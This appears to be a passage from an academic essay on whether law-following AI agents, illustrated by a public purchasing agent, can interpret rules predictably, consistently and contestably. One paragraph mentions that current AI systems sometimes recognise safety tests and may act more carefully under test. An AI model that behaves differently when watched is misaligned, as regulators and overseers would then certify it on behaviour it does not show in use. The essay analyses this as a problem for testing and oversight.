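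*Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964) is closer than *Johnson* to the problem of an unstable reader, because the fault lay in a surprising reading of a clear text rather than in the text itself. Two Black students sat down in the restaurant section of a South Carolina drugstore, where only white customers were served. The state's trespass statute applied to people who entered after receiving notice to stay out. The students received no such notice before they sat down, but they stayed after the manager asked them to leave. South Carolina's highest court upheld their convictions by interpreting the statute to cover a refusal to leave. The US Supreme Court reversed, because neither the statute nor earlier decisions had warned the students of that interpretation. It considered an unforeseeable reading of a precise statute worse in one respect than a vague statute, which at least alerts people that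 it might apply to them.

Neither decision would help a supplier who complains about the purchasing agent. The rule against splitting is not a criminal law, and the Constitution guarantees due process only to people who stand to lose life, liberty or property. A supplier who only hopes to bid usually has none of these at stake. The cases are useful here for their reasoning, which treats an unpredictable reading as an injury in itself, even if the words could support it.

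### Who needs to predict the reading

An employer generally has to pay when an employee commits a civil wrong on the job. O'Keefe and colleagues describe proposals to make the principals of AI agents liable on the same basis. They see law-following design as a complement to such liability, most useful where the threat of having to pay is weak. A principal who may be liable wants to know which of the agent's decisions are risky. In the purchasing example, the agency's purchasing officer will have to explain herself if an auditor later decides that the two $6,000 orders were one purchase. She could allow extra weeks for tenders if she knew that the agent always took the strict view, or tell it to send related orders to her if she knew that it always took the permissive one. Because its reading shifts, she has to check every pair of related orders herself, which is work the agent was supposed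 to save her.

Sometimes the principal will not have to pay. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a startup whose founder leaves a team of agents to work unsupervised. One scrapes websites, possibly against their terms of service, and another writes forecasts that may amount to fraud. Kolt points out that it would be difficult to hold the founder liable for what autonomous agents do. If nobody is liable, the website owner or the misled investor bears the loss, and so has even more reason to want to know beforehand how the agent will behave.

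The supplier needs to know how the agent will treat one particular purchase. A small firm that sells laboratory equipment must choose between preparing for a $12,000 tender, which takes staff time, and offering the department a quick quote for $6,000. The firm can plan around a settled reading, even a wrong one. If the agent changes its reading, the firm may prepare for a tender that never comes, or send a quote for an order that the agent then refuses to place.

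A regulator that must approve the agent decides once, before most of the purchases are made. It needs to know how often the agent will break the rule and in what kinds of cases, rather than what will happen to any particular firm. If the agent's reading depends on how a request is worded, the regulator may approve the agent based on behavior that the agent won't repeat in use.

### A known rate of violations

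A regulator might reply that it is enough to know how often an agent breaks the law. Governments license drugs that harm some patients, although doctors cannot predict which patients will be harmed. Suppose that human staff break the purchasing rules in 3% of their decisions and an agent does so in 1%. Replacing the staff with the agent would prevent two-thirds of the violations, and it would be odd to refuse because the rest are unpredictable. This is the best objection to the second premise, since it shows that a law can reduce wrongdoing by an agent even when its individual decisions are unpredictable.

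Kolt and colleagues write that one of the choices designers of law-abiding systems have to make is the level of assurance, which can be a probabilistic specification or a formal guarantee. A formal guarantee would mean going back to coded rules, so for most laws a regulator will have to accept a probabilistic specification.

Testing can put an upper limit on the agent's rate of violations. Say the regulator gives the agent 300 purchasing files that each have a clear right answer, and the agent makes no unlawful purchase. If its true rate of violations is r and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% when r is 1%. An agent with a higher rate would fail at least one test more than 95% of the time, so the regulator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly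 three divided by the number of clean tests. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a year could pass and still commit 100 violations a year. To lower that to 10, the regulator would need about 3,000 clean tests. A single violation among the original 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, and thirty files run ten times each are not 300 independent tests. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 almost always repeated its answer when the request stayed the same. If an agent always repeats its answer, 270 of the 300 runs add no information, and thirty clean files support a limit no lower than 9.5%.

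The tests must also resemble the agent's real work. An agent might break the rule in 0.1% of cases when an order arrives on the standard request form, but in 10% when it arrives in a forwarded email. A regulator that tests only forms has a 74% chance of getting 300 clean results. If a fifth of the agency's orders come by email, the true rate is about 2.1%, or 208 violations in 10,000 decisions, which is more than twice the maximum the regulator calculated from its tests. That maximum is correct for forms but doesn't apply to emails. If the regulator had picked its 300 files at random from the agency's real orders, the chance of 300 clean results would have been only 0.2%.

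Experiments on the wording of legal questions suggest that such differences are a real possibility, though nobody has measured them in a purchasing agent. Testing the agent on a random sample of real files is the obvious remedy, but the result goes out of date whenever the developer replaces the model or the agency redesigns its forms. Sampling also fails if the agent can tell a test from a real order. Kolt and colleagues list this among the known problems with current systems, which sometimes recognize safety tests. An agent that is more careful under test will commit violations more often in use than in tests, even if the wording is identical.

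Counting violations also requires an answer key, and in borderline cases there isn't one. A regulator can run each file twice, presented in two different ways, and count how often the agent contradicts itself without having to decide which answer is right. If the agent never contradicted itself on 300 randomly chosen files, the regulator could conclude with the same confidence that the agent would contradict itself on no more than about 1% of such files. The regulator would still have to count violations separately, because an agent that always approves split orders never contradicts itself.

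Even an accurate rate would not tell the equipment supplier what to do, because agents that go wrong in different ways can have the same rate. One agent with a 1% rate might go wrong at random on one order in a hundred, whoever the supplier is. Each supplier could then be 99% sure of lawful treatment but could do nothing about the remaining 1%. Another agent might handle everything properly except laboratory equipment, which makes up 1% of its orders and which it always gets wrong. Laboratory suppliers who knew this could predict the agent perfectly and would expect unlawful treatment.

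Lawyers also deal in probabilities. Holmes described the law in 1897 as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact", and a lawyer may tell a client that she has a 70% chance of winning. But the lawyer bases that estimate on the facts of the case, and the client can often improve her chances by changing what she does. For example, if motive determines whether a purchase counts as split, a department can protect itself by recording why it ordered the items separately. It can't protect itself in this way if the agent's reading depends on the order in which the agent opened two emails.

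The objection therefore holds for the regulator, provided that the tests match the agent's work. It partly holds for a principal, who can insure against a known rate of violations or set money aside. It fails for the supplier, so the premise must be narrower: people who deal with an agent can rely on the law only if they can predict how the agent will read it in their own case.

### Whether an agent owes anyone notice

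Someone could accept that the supplier is worse off and still deny that the agent has wronged it. On this view, lawmakers owe people notice of the law, but those who merely obey it do not. A shopkeeper has no duty to announce how she interprets the tax code. If she gets it wrong, the tax authorities correct her, and nobody concludes that the code is unclear because she changed her mind. Fuller addressed his eight requirements to the people who make and administer law, and the students in *Bouie* were complaining about a court.

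For private agents this objection is largely right. Suppose a furniture company adopts the same $10,000 rule as its own policy and its agent applies the rule erratically. The company wrote the rule for its own benefit and can waive it, so a supplier who misses a tender has lost nothing it was owed. Some laws do protect outsiders, such as a statute that forbids a company to discriminate among job applicants. Even then, an applicant can learn from the statute what the company owes her, and the agent's changing reading does not alter that duty. However, a developer who sells an agent as law-following invites people to rely on its refusals, and the invitation is misleading if nobody can tell when the agent will refuse.

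The public agency's agent differs because it administers the rule as well as obeying it. A ban on splitting purchases restrains the government for the benefit of suppliers and taxpayers. When the agent decides that two orders are separate, its decision is an official action, which Fuller thought should match the declared rule. A human purchasing officer who approved the orders on Monday and refused them on Tuesday would fail the supplier, and the agency has the same duty when software replaces her. The demand for notice is therefore strongest for the agents that O'Keefe and colleagues most want to make law-following.

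An agent run by a private firm can also exercise public power, as when a state hires a company to screen applications for a benefit and the company uses an AI agent to do it. American courts treat private companies as part of the state only in limited circumstances, so these applicants may have a weaker constitutional claim than people who deal with a government agency directly, but they need to know how the agent will read the rules just as much.

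### What regulators would test before deployment

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. They differ on who would do the testing and what the results would lead to.

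Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment, even for internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed by early December. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three proposals, but note that most of it would not take effect for eighteen months.

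Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the testing. Targeted News Service carried his announcement on December 3. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent testers, but it would set no binding federal safety standards. The original version, which Trahan sponsored with the Republican Jay Obernolte and others, went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's entry for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of the revision on November 19 and promised the full text later.

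These designs place the burden of uncertainty on different parties. MONITOR requires a developer to get approval before release, so a test that cannot rule out a 1% rate of violations counts against the developer. The July version of FRONTIER would also have let the government restrict a model by emergency order. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the government would have had to justify such an order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. At that hearing, the same inconclusive test would have counted against the government.

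All this testing targets dangers much larger than a split purchase. An earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of the most powerful systems to submit them to the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's text on Congress.wiki lists what the tests might reveal, including a model's potential as a weapon, its ability to copy itself, and scheming. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on advanced models, but these center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The California and New York laws also touch on the concern behind law-following AI. Kolt notes that both refer to the risk that a model will do something that would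 be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. These crimes have borderline cases too, but a regulator could fill a long test with clear ones.

Even for the larger dangers, testing methods are unfinished. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* notes that developers already work with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on evaluations before deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) replies that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in favor of the original FRONTIER bill, concedes that nobody can say how much testing is enough to call a system safe. For one narrow property, such as whether an agent splits purchases,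 testers can use the rule of three to work out how much testing is enough, if they can draw a fair sample of the cases the agent will meet.

Federal evaluators would struggle to draw one because they would examine a general model at the company that made it, before thousands of customers had written their own instructions for it and connected it to their own forms and files. The wording in use would almost always differ from the wording in the tests, and if the model's interpretations are unstable, that difference can be enough to change its answer. Kolt and colleagues call for evaluations of legal compliance in real-world settings. A public agency is better placed than a federal laboratory to run one on its purchasing agent, because it has years of old orders on file, written in the words its departments use.

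## Treating like cases alike

Accurate advance warning would not resolve every complaint about the purchasing agent. Suppose two departments in the agency each want a laboratory freezer and a matching monitoring unit at $6,000 apiece, one from a supplier called Alder and the other from a supplier called Birch. The departments knew the same things at the same time and sent in the same request. On Monday the agent places the Alder purchase as two separate orders. On Tuesday it refuses to split the Birch purchase and puts the whole $12,000 out to bid, and a cheaper firm wins. If the agency had announced that its agent approves 70% of such pairs, Birch could have planned for the risk, but it would still want to know why Alder got the sale.

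### A principle that may be empty

In *The Concept of Law*, Hart says the leading precept of justice is "treat like cases alike", and adds that one must also treat different cases differently. He thought the precept was incomplete because any two people are alike in some ways and different in others, so nobody can apply it without a standard for which resemblances count. That standard varies with the subject. Hart compared it to the word "tall", since a tall child may be no taller than a short man. People who argue about what the law should be are often arguing about the standard. But Hart thought that the law itself supplies the standard for judging whether an official has applied it justly. A court applies a murder statute justly if it convicts people who did what the statute forbids and nobody else.

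The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the idea more demanding. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he imagined a legislature divided over abortion that compromises by forbidding it to women born in even years and allowing it to women born in odd years. Almost everyone would reject this "checkerboard" law, including people who think abortion is murder and might be expected to prefer preventing half the murders to preventing none. Dworkin argued that such a law lacks what he called integrity, because the state would have to rely on a principle to justify one half of the law and deny the same principle to justify the other. The purchasing agency lacks integrity in the same sense. To defend Alder's orders, it must say that two items ordered in good faith are two purchases, but to defend refusing Birch's, it must say that they are one.

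In 1982 the law professor Peter Westen argued that the principle of treating like cases alike is empty. To know whether two people are alike, one needs a rule that specifies which of their features matter and how to treat people who have them. Once one has that rule, one can simply follow it, and the principle adds nothing. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) illustrates the point with a tall man and a short woman who are equally good at making widgets. They are alike to an employer hiring widget makers but not to a coach picking a men's basketball team.

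Westen's critics agreed that equality is insufficient by itself but denied that it is useless. Some replied that without it, differences in treatment would need no justification. Others objected that his method would eliminate rules along with equality. Christopher Peters agreed with Westen that the traditional formula is a tautology, but he stated another version that is not. Under that version, the fact that one person received a certain treatment is itself a reason to give it to another person in the same position. Awkwardly, if Alder's orders were illegal, that version gives a reason to place Birch's illegally as well.

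### What Birch can complain of

Part of Westen's objection does not apply here. The facts of Alder's and Birch's cases are identical, so nobody has to decide which resemblances matter. The cases are alike whether the rule depends on motive or on a single need. The rest of the objection is that the comparison is redundant, because Birch's complaint is really about the rule and has nothing to do with Alder. Whether that is right depends on what the rule requires.

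If the rule plainly allows the two orders, the agent misapplied it to Birch, and Birch would have the same complaint if Alder did not exist. If the rule plainly forbids them, Birch got the treatment the law prescribes, and the mistake was in Alder's favor. The firms that never got to bid against Alder are then the ones with a grievance. In both situations, Westen is right that comparing Birch with Alder adds nothing.

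The comparison matters when the rule leaves the question open, as it may for related equipment. Neither answer is then a mistake, so Birch can complain only that the agent read the law one way for Alder and another way for Birch. Philosophers call such a complaint comparative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* treats both comparative and non-comparative complaints as part of the debate about unfair algorithms. The principle of treating like cases alike therefore adds almost nothing when a rule is clear, but it is needed in unclear cases, where one would also expect an agent to change its answer most often.

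On one view, such treatment is unjust in itself. A public body owes a justification to anyone it treats worse than another person, and the order in which a computer opened two emails does not provide one. Even if Birch lost little and had no right to the sale, the agency failed to treat it as a firm with the same standing as Alder.

### Whether one arbitrary decision wrongs anyone

Creel, a philosopher, and Hellman, a law professor, reject the general form of this view. They discuss decisions by private employers and lenders, such as a manager's decision to interview only applicants with purple shoelaces. They ask what an applicant could mean by calling that decision arbitrary, and find no meaning that supports a general right against such decisions.

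She might mean that the decision was unpredictable. People have an interest in being able to plan, but they have no general right to predictable employers. If the employer had advertised different criteria, it might have wronged her by breaking a promise or inviting her to rely on them, though Creel and Hellman are unsure that reliance would be enough in most cases. She might mean that no rule governed the decision, but an algorithm follows rules. Or she might mean that the criterion was irrational because shoelaces do not predict good work. That would imply that the employer owes her a duty to pursue its own interests efficiently, which would be a strange duty to owe an applicant. Rejecting her because of her race would wrong her, but racial proxies are sometimes useful to an employer, so irrationality cannot be what makes them wrong.

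Creel and Hellman also consider the principle that like cases should be treated alike. If this means an employer must apply its selection rule consistently, they expect algorithms to comply, since an algorithm gives the same result for the same inputs. If the principle instead requires a rule that sorts people more accurately, appealing to it repeats the complaint about efficiency.

Creel and Hellman reasonably expected consistency from the screening software they had in mind. But many agents built on language models can answer differently when someone rewords a request, and sometimes when nothing has changed. Birch's complaint is the one Creel and Hellman thought unlikely to arise.

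Creel and Hellman's argument also does not extend to public purchasing. It concerns fields with no specific criteria for decisions, and they make exceptions for criminal justice and for people who were promised a certain procedure. It would excuse the furniture company with its erratic bidding policy, but the agency invites firms to do business under a published rule. Creel and Hellman could say that the agency does wrong by departing from its announced criteria, and that whether it acts arbitrarily doesn't matter. In borderline cases this distinction is slight, because each decision taken alone fits the rule's wording. The agency departs from its criteria by applying two rules after telling both firms that one governed their orders.

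The other half of *The Algorithmic Leviathan* is about scale. An applicant rejected by one eccentric manager can apply elsewhere. If the same software screens applicants for most employers in a field, she may be rejected by all of them for the same accidental feature of her file. Over a third of the Fortune 100 used the same provider, HireVue, when Creel and Hellman wrote. They regard exclusion on this scale as a moral problem even when a sensible criterion provides some justification for it, which an arbitrary criterion does not.

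Suppose that each of ten agencies has a 30% chance of refusing an order like Birch's. If the refusals are independent, Birch can expect about three, and the chance that all ten refuse is about six in a million. If all ten use the same agent with one settled reading, and that reading has a 30% chance of being the strict one, Birch can still expect three refusals on average, but the chance that all ten refuse is 30%.

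Creel and Hellman therefore propose remedies that reduce uniformity, including building some randomness into the algorithms. An unstable agent is already somewhat random, though by accident. If randomness remedies exclusion, perhaps Birch should welcome the agent's instability.

### Drawing lots

People accept random selection in serious matters. In 2008 Oregon could afford to add about 10,000 adults to its public health insurance. Nearly 90,000 signed up, and the state drew names. For decades the Federal Acquisition Regulation required officials to draw lots between equally low sealed bids when they had no other way to break the tie. The draw had to have at least three witnesses and be open to the bidders if time allowed. Creel and Hellman observe that lotteries often serve as the model of a fair procedure, and that an institution can have a good reason for choosing by lot even though the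 draw itself involves no reasons.

Drawing lots is fair in these cases because there is not enough for everyone and the claims are equally good. A legal reading is not scarce. Oregon could not insure everyone who applied, but the agency could have given Alder and Birch the same reading, whichever reading it chose.

An unstable agent also doesn't give everyone the same chance. Its answer may depend on whether a department uses the standard form or a forwarded email, so one firm may have a 95% chance of approval and another 50%. Departments that buy often could learn which phrasing works, an advantage that would count as cheating in a lottery.

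The agent also presents its result as a judgment. The legal expert who read the contradictory answers in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment found no unsound analysis on either side. Birch may therefore receive a competent paragraph explaining why its two orders are one purchase, while Alder's file contains an equally competent paragraph explaining why two such orders are two purchases. Birch might spend weeks preparing a reply to an argument that did not determine the outcome. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the law professor Eric Posner raised the same doubt in an April 2026 lecture. He said that models acting as judges give plausible reasons, but that it is unclear whether those reasons produced the decision.

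An agency could stop concealing that it decides doubtful pairs by lot, but disclosure would not be enough. In 2007 Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge, James Michael Shull, from office, partly because he had tossed a coin in court to decide which parent would have a child for Christmas. He deceived nobody about the coin, but the law required him to consider the child's interests, and the result of a coin toss does not depend on them.

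One could object that at the edge of a rule the legal reasons have run out, so a coin is as good a guide as any. Suppose that is true. The agency could then toss the coin once, to choose between the strict and the permissive reading, and apply the result to every supplier from then on. The choice would be just as arbitrary as before, but Alder and Birch would get the same answer. The principle of like cases does not forbid an arbitrary choice between two readings. What it forbids is making that choice afresh for each person. (Posner would still object to leaving even the single toss to a model. In a close case, he told his audience, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".)

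### Judges disagree too

Human officials fall far short of this standard. In a 1974 study for the Federal Judicial Center, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave fifty federal judges identical files on a set of convicted defendants and asked what sentences they would impose. For one man convicted of extortion, the answers ran from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared immigration judges' asylum decisions. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. The judges heard different applicants, so differences between the cases may explain some of the gap, but hardly most of it.

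Researchers can rarely repeat the 1974 design. *The Judge Variable* (2025) notes that judges tend to take offense at the suggestion that they are inconsistent, and instead trains a separate model on each judge's past decisions and compares the models' outputs on the same case.

A single judge is also inconsistent from one case to the next. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained one model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court or commit crimes, and another to predict what the judges would do. Even the second model did better than the judges at reducing crime, probably because judges respond to vivid but uninformative details of individual cases, which a model of their general practice leaves out.

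In *Judge AI*, Posner and Shivam Saran repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. The task was to decide an appeal in an international war crimes case. Sympathy for the defendant is legally irrelevant to such an appeal, so a judge who upholds the conviction of an unpleasant defendant but overturns that of a likable one is treating like cases differently. Sympathy swayed the judges but not GPT-4o, so the model did better at treating like cases alike.

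Their second experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a car accident case. According to the Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, a driver injures a friend while giving them a lift, and the court has to decide which state's law applies. The experimenters varied the place of the accident, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to use a rule or a standard. (Under a rule, the court might have to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Under a standard, it might have to find the state with the closest connection to the dispute.) OpenAI's GPT-5 got the law right every time. The 61 federal judges who faced the same problem reached inconsistent results and sometimes made errors of fact or law. They made mistakes under both the rule and the standard, and followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, though the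 difference was not statistically significant.

Differences in the questions probably explain why GPT-5 had a perfect record while Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured instability. Posner and Saran used a problem that a careful reader could solve from the materials supplied, whereas every case Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used had divided the judges of an appeal court. A model may be more consistent than judges on problems with a clear answer and still answer inconsistently on open ones, where Birch's complaint arises.

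*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on six short cases in which following the rule conflicted with a just result. Across about 50,000 decisions, the models varied far less than the people. They were also more extreme, largely ignoring justice when told to follow the law and disregarding the law when told to decide justly. Supplying precedents made little difference, whereas in *Judge AI* precedent strongly affected GPT-4o, so how models use precedent may depend heavily on the task. The models' sensitivity to instructions also limits the value of their consistency, because two offices that use the same model but word its general instructions differently could each treat their own suppliers alike and still reach opposite results.

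In a passage quoted by the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, Posner and Saran call the apparent weakness of human judges a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. They add that the model decided much as law students do, and that few people would prefer students on the bench. They do not conclude that models should replace judges. Their argument is a fair defense of mercy, but it does little to justify treating like cases differently. A judge who bends a rule for a good reason should bend it for everyone to whom the reason applies, and a party's likability is not obviously a good reason. The argument is even weaker for a purchasing officer, who has no authority to relax the bidding rules for the sake of justice.

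If an agent varies less than the officials it replaces, it treats like cases more alike than they did, so any objection to its remaining instability applies more strongly to the officials. None of these experiments measured purchasing officers, but it would be surprising if they agreed with one another much more than federal judges do. Suppose the agency has ten officers, each with a fixed view of related orders. Seven would approve them, three would refuse, and files go to officers at random. Two suppliers with identical facts would then get opposite answers 42% of the time, the same rate as with a single agent that approves such orders at random 70% of the time.

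The officers' disagreement is at least easier to find and settle. Each view belongs to a particular officer, so a manager who discovers the difference can call a meeting and impose one answer. With an unstable agent, the manager can't trace the strict view or the permissive one to any part of the agency. But once someone finds a way to make the agent stable, the agency can apply it to every purchase at once, while the ten officers will need reminders and their eventual replacements will have to be taught the agreed answer.

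The agent treats like cases differently at the same rate over a thousand decisions as over ten, but scale changes what happens when that variation disappears. Suppose the agency handles 1,000 doubtful pairs a year. The ten officers would approve about 700, and so would the unstable agent. A perfectly stable agent would approve all 1,000 or none. If an auditor later ruled that every such pair was a single purchase, the officers would have made about 700 unlawful decisions, and the stable agent would have made either 1,000 or none.

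### One mistake, repeated everywhere

Uniformity also carries a danger, which Kolt calls "legal monoculture". Because a few models are much better than the rest, he expects most agents to run on a handful of them. An agent that drafts legislation and another that writes judicial opinions may then share a base model, and with it the same biases, legal values and quirks. Agents that look independent would make correlated decisions, and the law they produce would be brittle because one flaw could appear everywhere at once. Kolt acknowledges in a note that greater consistency might instead strengthen the rule of law. Both can be true, since uniform agents would give Alder and Birch the same answer, but if that answer were wrong, other agents would be unlikely to contradict it.

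Competition between developers may not help much. Creel and Hellman give an example from image recognition, where rival programs trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, made similar mistakes. Such programs relied so heavily on background texture that they confidently labeled a squirrel leaning on wet stone a sea lion, and a dragonfly on a woven lawn chair a manhole cover. Developers of language models likewise draw on much the same public writing.

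The experiment on missing contract terms, in which different models kept giving the same answer, shows what correlated legal errors might look like. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals are structured and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. The models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal and much weaker on unusual deals. They still beat every group of human readers on those deals, so their weakness there is not a reason to go back to people. But their errors disproportionately affect people with unusual arrangements, and someone who seeks a second opinion from another company's model may well get the same wrong answer.

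Models do not all interpret the law alike. Any two that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested disagreed on at least a fifth of the questions, and their answers tended to be unstable on different questions. Models seem to agree where ordinary practice points to an answer and disagree on disputes that also divide judges. If so, shared error is mostly a risk in unusual cases that look ordinary, and unequal treatment is mostly a risk where the law is unsettled.

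A consistent interpretation can also be worse than the judgment of inconsistent people. *Man and machine* compares judges deciding alone with the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring system that some American courts use for bail. The recommendations misclassified more defendants than the judges did. They also wrongly predicted new offenses more often, which made them needlessly harsh about cash bail. A court that always followed them would have treated defendants more uniformly, but it would have treated many of them worse.

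O'Keefe and colleagues describe a version of the problem in which the shared mistake comes from a court. Suppose that law-following agents take their interpretation of a statute from judicial decisions, and that a single district judge can change how all of them behave. An eccentric or wrong ruling would then take effect in every office and company that uses such agents. O'Keefe and colleagues write that even if every judge acted in good faith, this arrangement would magnify individual judges' legal philosophies. It would also increase the pressure on judges from people who want to control what the agents do.

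American law ordinarily limits the reach of one trial judge. A district judge's interpretation does not bind other judges, and in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions that protect everyone in the country rather than just the parties to the case. A fleet of agents designed to adopt each new ruling would restore that reach, even though no one had decided to restore it. It would also remove a benefit of disagreement between courts. When judges in different places read a statute differently, each reading is tested in real cases before a higher court chooses one, and a bad reading does limited harm in the meantime.

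O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that disputes about the law governing these agents should go first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country. Congress already sends certain election cases to three-judge panels. This use of a lottery is acceptable because the judges are drawn openly, before they hear the case, and their interpretation then applies to everybody.

### Consistency within one authority

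Birch's complaint is against the agency that published the rule. If Alder had sold to an agency in another state with a similarly worded rule, Birch could not accuse anyone of unequal treatment, because the two agencies answer to different legislatures and may reasonably settle a doubtful point differently. An authority owes equal treatment to the people under its own rules. All of an agency's agents must therefore apply the same reading of a rule to all its suppliers, however the request arrives and whichever department sends it, but agents elsewhere in the country need not share that reading.

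This leaves room for most of the variety that Creel and Hellman, and Kolt, want to preserve. If ten agencies each settle the question for themselves, some will probably choose the strict reading and some the permissive one. A supplier whom one agency refuses can try another, a bad reading stays within one agency, and no supplier's answer depends on a random draw. The agencies would have to choose separately, though. If all ten adopted their common model's reading, the result would be as uniform as a single national rule, but nobody would have enacted it.

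Federal statutes are harder, because one legislature has made one law for the whole country, and the principle seems to require one reading of it everywhere. But federal appeal courts in different regions sometimes interpret the same statute differently for years before the Supreme Court intervenes, so a person's rights depend for a time on where she lives. The legal system accepts this inequality partly to avoid settling a national question on one court's first attempt. Agents that followed the appeal court of their own region would reproduce this compromise, treating people within a region alike and differing only where the courts openly differ.

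An agency that discovers an error should correct it, even though later suppliers will then be treated differently from earlier ones. Creel and Hellman point out that the principle of treating like cases alike, taken by itself, would require an algorithm that has misjudged one person to misjudge the next in the same way. If an auditor rules in June that a freezer and its monitoring unit are one purchase, this new legal guidance explains why the agent approved Alder's orders in May and refused Birch's in July. If an unannounced model update changed the agent's answer instead, the agency would have no explanation to give Birch.

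## Contesting the agent's reading

An explanation would help Birch because the firm could dispute it. Birch might show that the agent had overlooked an email, or argue that a monitoring unit compatible with any freezer is a separate purchase. Contestability is an affected person's ability to challenge a decision and its reasons before someone who can change it. It could make up for some of the agent's unpredictability. Trial judges are unpredictable too, and people tolerate this partly because a higher court can correct them.

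### Law as something people argue about

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), argues that most theories of the rule of law neglect procedure. Fuller's eight requirements, for instance, nearly all concern the form of legal rules. Yet people in Pakistan who demanded the rule of law were defending judges the government was trying to dismiss, and lawyers who invoked it for the detainees at Guantánamo Bay were asking for hearings.

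Waldron therefore lists ten procedural requirements alongside Fuller's eight principles. A government should not impose a penalty, stigma or serious loss on anyone without a hearing before an impartial tribunal, where the person can present evidence and argue about what the law means. The tribunal must give reasons that respond to those arguments, and the person must have some right of appeal. Waldron bases these requirements on dignity. A person has their own view of how a rule applies to them, so applying it to them is different from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house.

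Waldron admits that argument makes the law less certain, since a litigant who wins a new reading of a statute upsets the plans of people who relied on the old one. He considers this tension largely unavoidable. Argument also creates a problem for the definition of an unstable reading, which counts an agent as unstable if a good argument changes its reading while the law and the facts stay the same. But someone made that argument openly, an opponent could answer it, and the agency can apply the new reading to the next firm. None of this is true when the order of two emails changes the agent's reading.

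Birch is a borderline case for Waldron's concern, because losing a $12,000 sale is not a penalty and may not be a serious loss. Waldron's list applies much more clearly to someone who loses a disability benefit. Some official decisions are also unsuited to a trial. Waldron quotes Fuller's warning that lawyers tend to "judicialize" every function of government, although courts are poor at allocating economic resources. A supplier probably has no claim to a formal hearing, but it could reasonably expect an official to read its complaint and overrule the agent if the complaint is sound.

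### What a challenge needs

Even a challenge this simple needs a decision the supplier can identify, the reasons that produced it, a reviewer with authority to change it, and a result that binds later decisions.

Birch knows that there was a decision because the agency announced a tender. When the agent reads the law permissively, it places two ordinary orders with no announcement, so the firms that might have bid against Alder don't know that there was a decision. If the agent never noticed the legal question, the agency has no record of a decision either. Instability makes such cases harder to find, because an auditor who sees that the agent sent one pair of related orders to tender cannot infer that it treated similar pairs the same way.

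Next, Birch needs to know why the agent refused. If the reason recorded in the agent's file is that the department knew from the start that it would need both items, Birch may be able to disprove it, but that will not help if the refusal actually resulted from the order of the emails.

Deciding who should be able to overrule the agent is also hard. If the department that wants the freezer can do so, the agent no longer restrains its principal, which was the purpose of making it law-following. If nobody can, a mistaken refusal is final. The reviewer should therefore be someone the department does not control, such as an auditor or a court. An unstable agent will keep that reviewer busy, because a firm has more reason to complain when it knows the decision could easily have gone the other way.

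### Why a second run is not an appeal

Suppose a clerk answers Birch's complaint by giving the agent the same file again, and this time it approves the two orders. Birch is content, but nobody has found a mistake in the first answer. The second answer came from the same model and documents, with no argument about the first, so it is no more likely to be right. A rival that wanted a tender would be just as justified in asking for a third run.

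If the agent approves such orders 70% of the time, and every refused firm gets one extra run, the share of firms approved rises to 91%, or to 97.3% with two extra runs. If rivals can instead demand one repeat of every approval, only 49% of firms end up approved. The share depends on who may ask for another run and how often, even though the rule against splitting stays the same.

The agency could run the agent 101 times and follow the majority, which would almost always favor approval. Birch and Alder would then get the same answer, at least if their requests arrived in the same form. But a majority vote only shows which reading the agent favors, and that reading may be wrong. The agency could also consult a different model for a separate reading, but it would still need a rule for which model to follow if the two disagreed.

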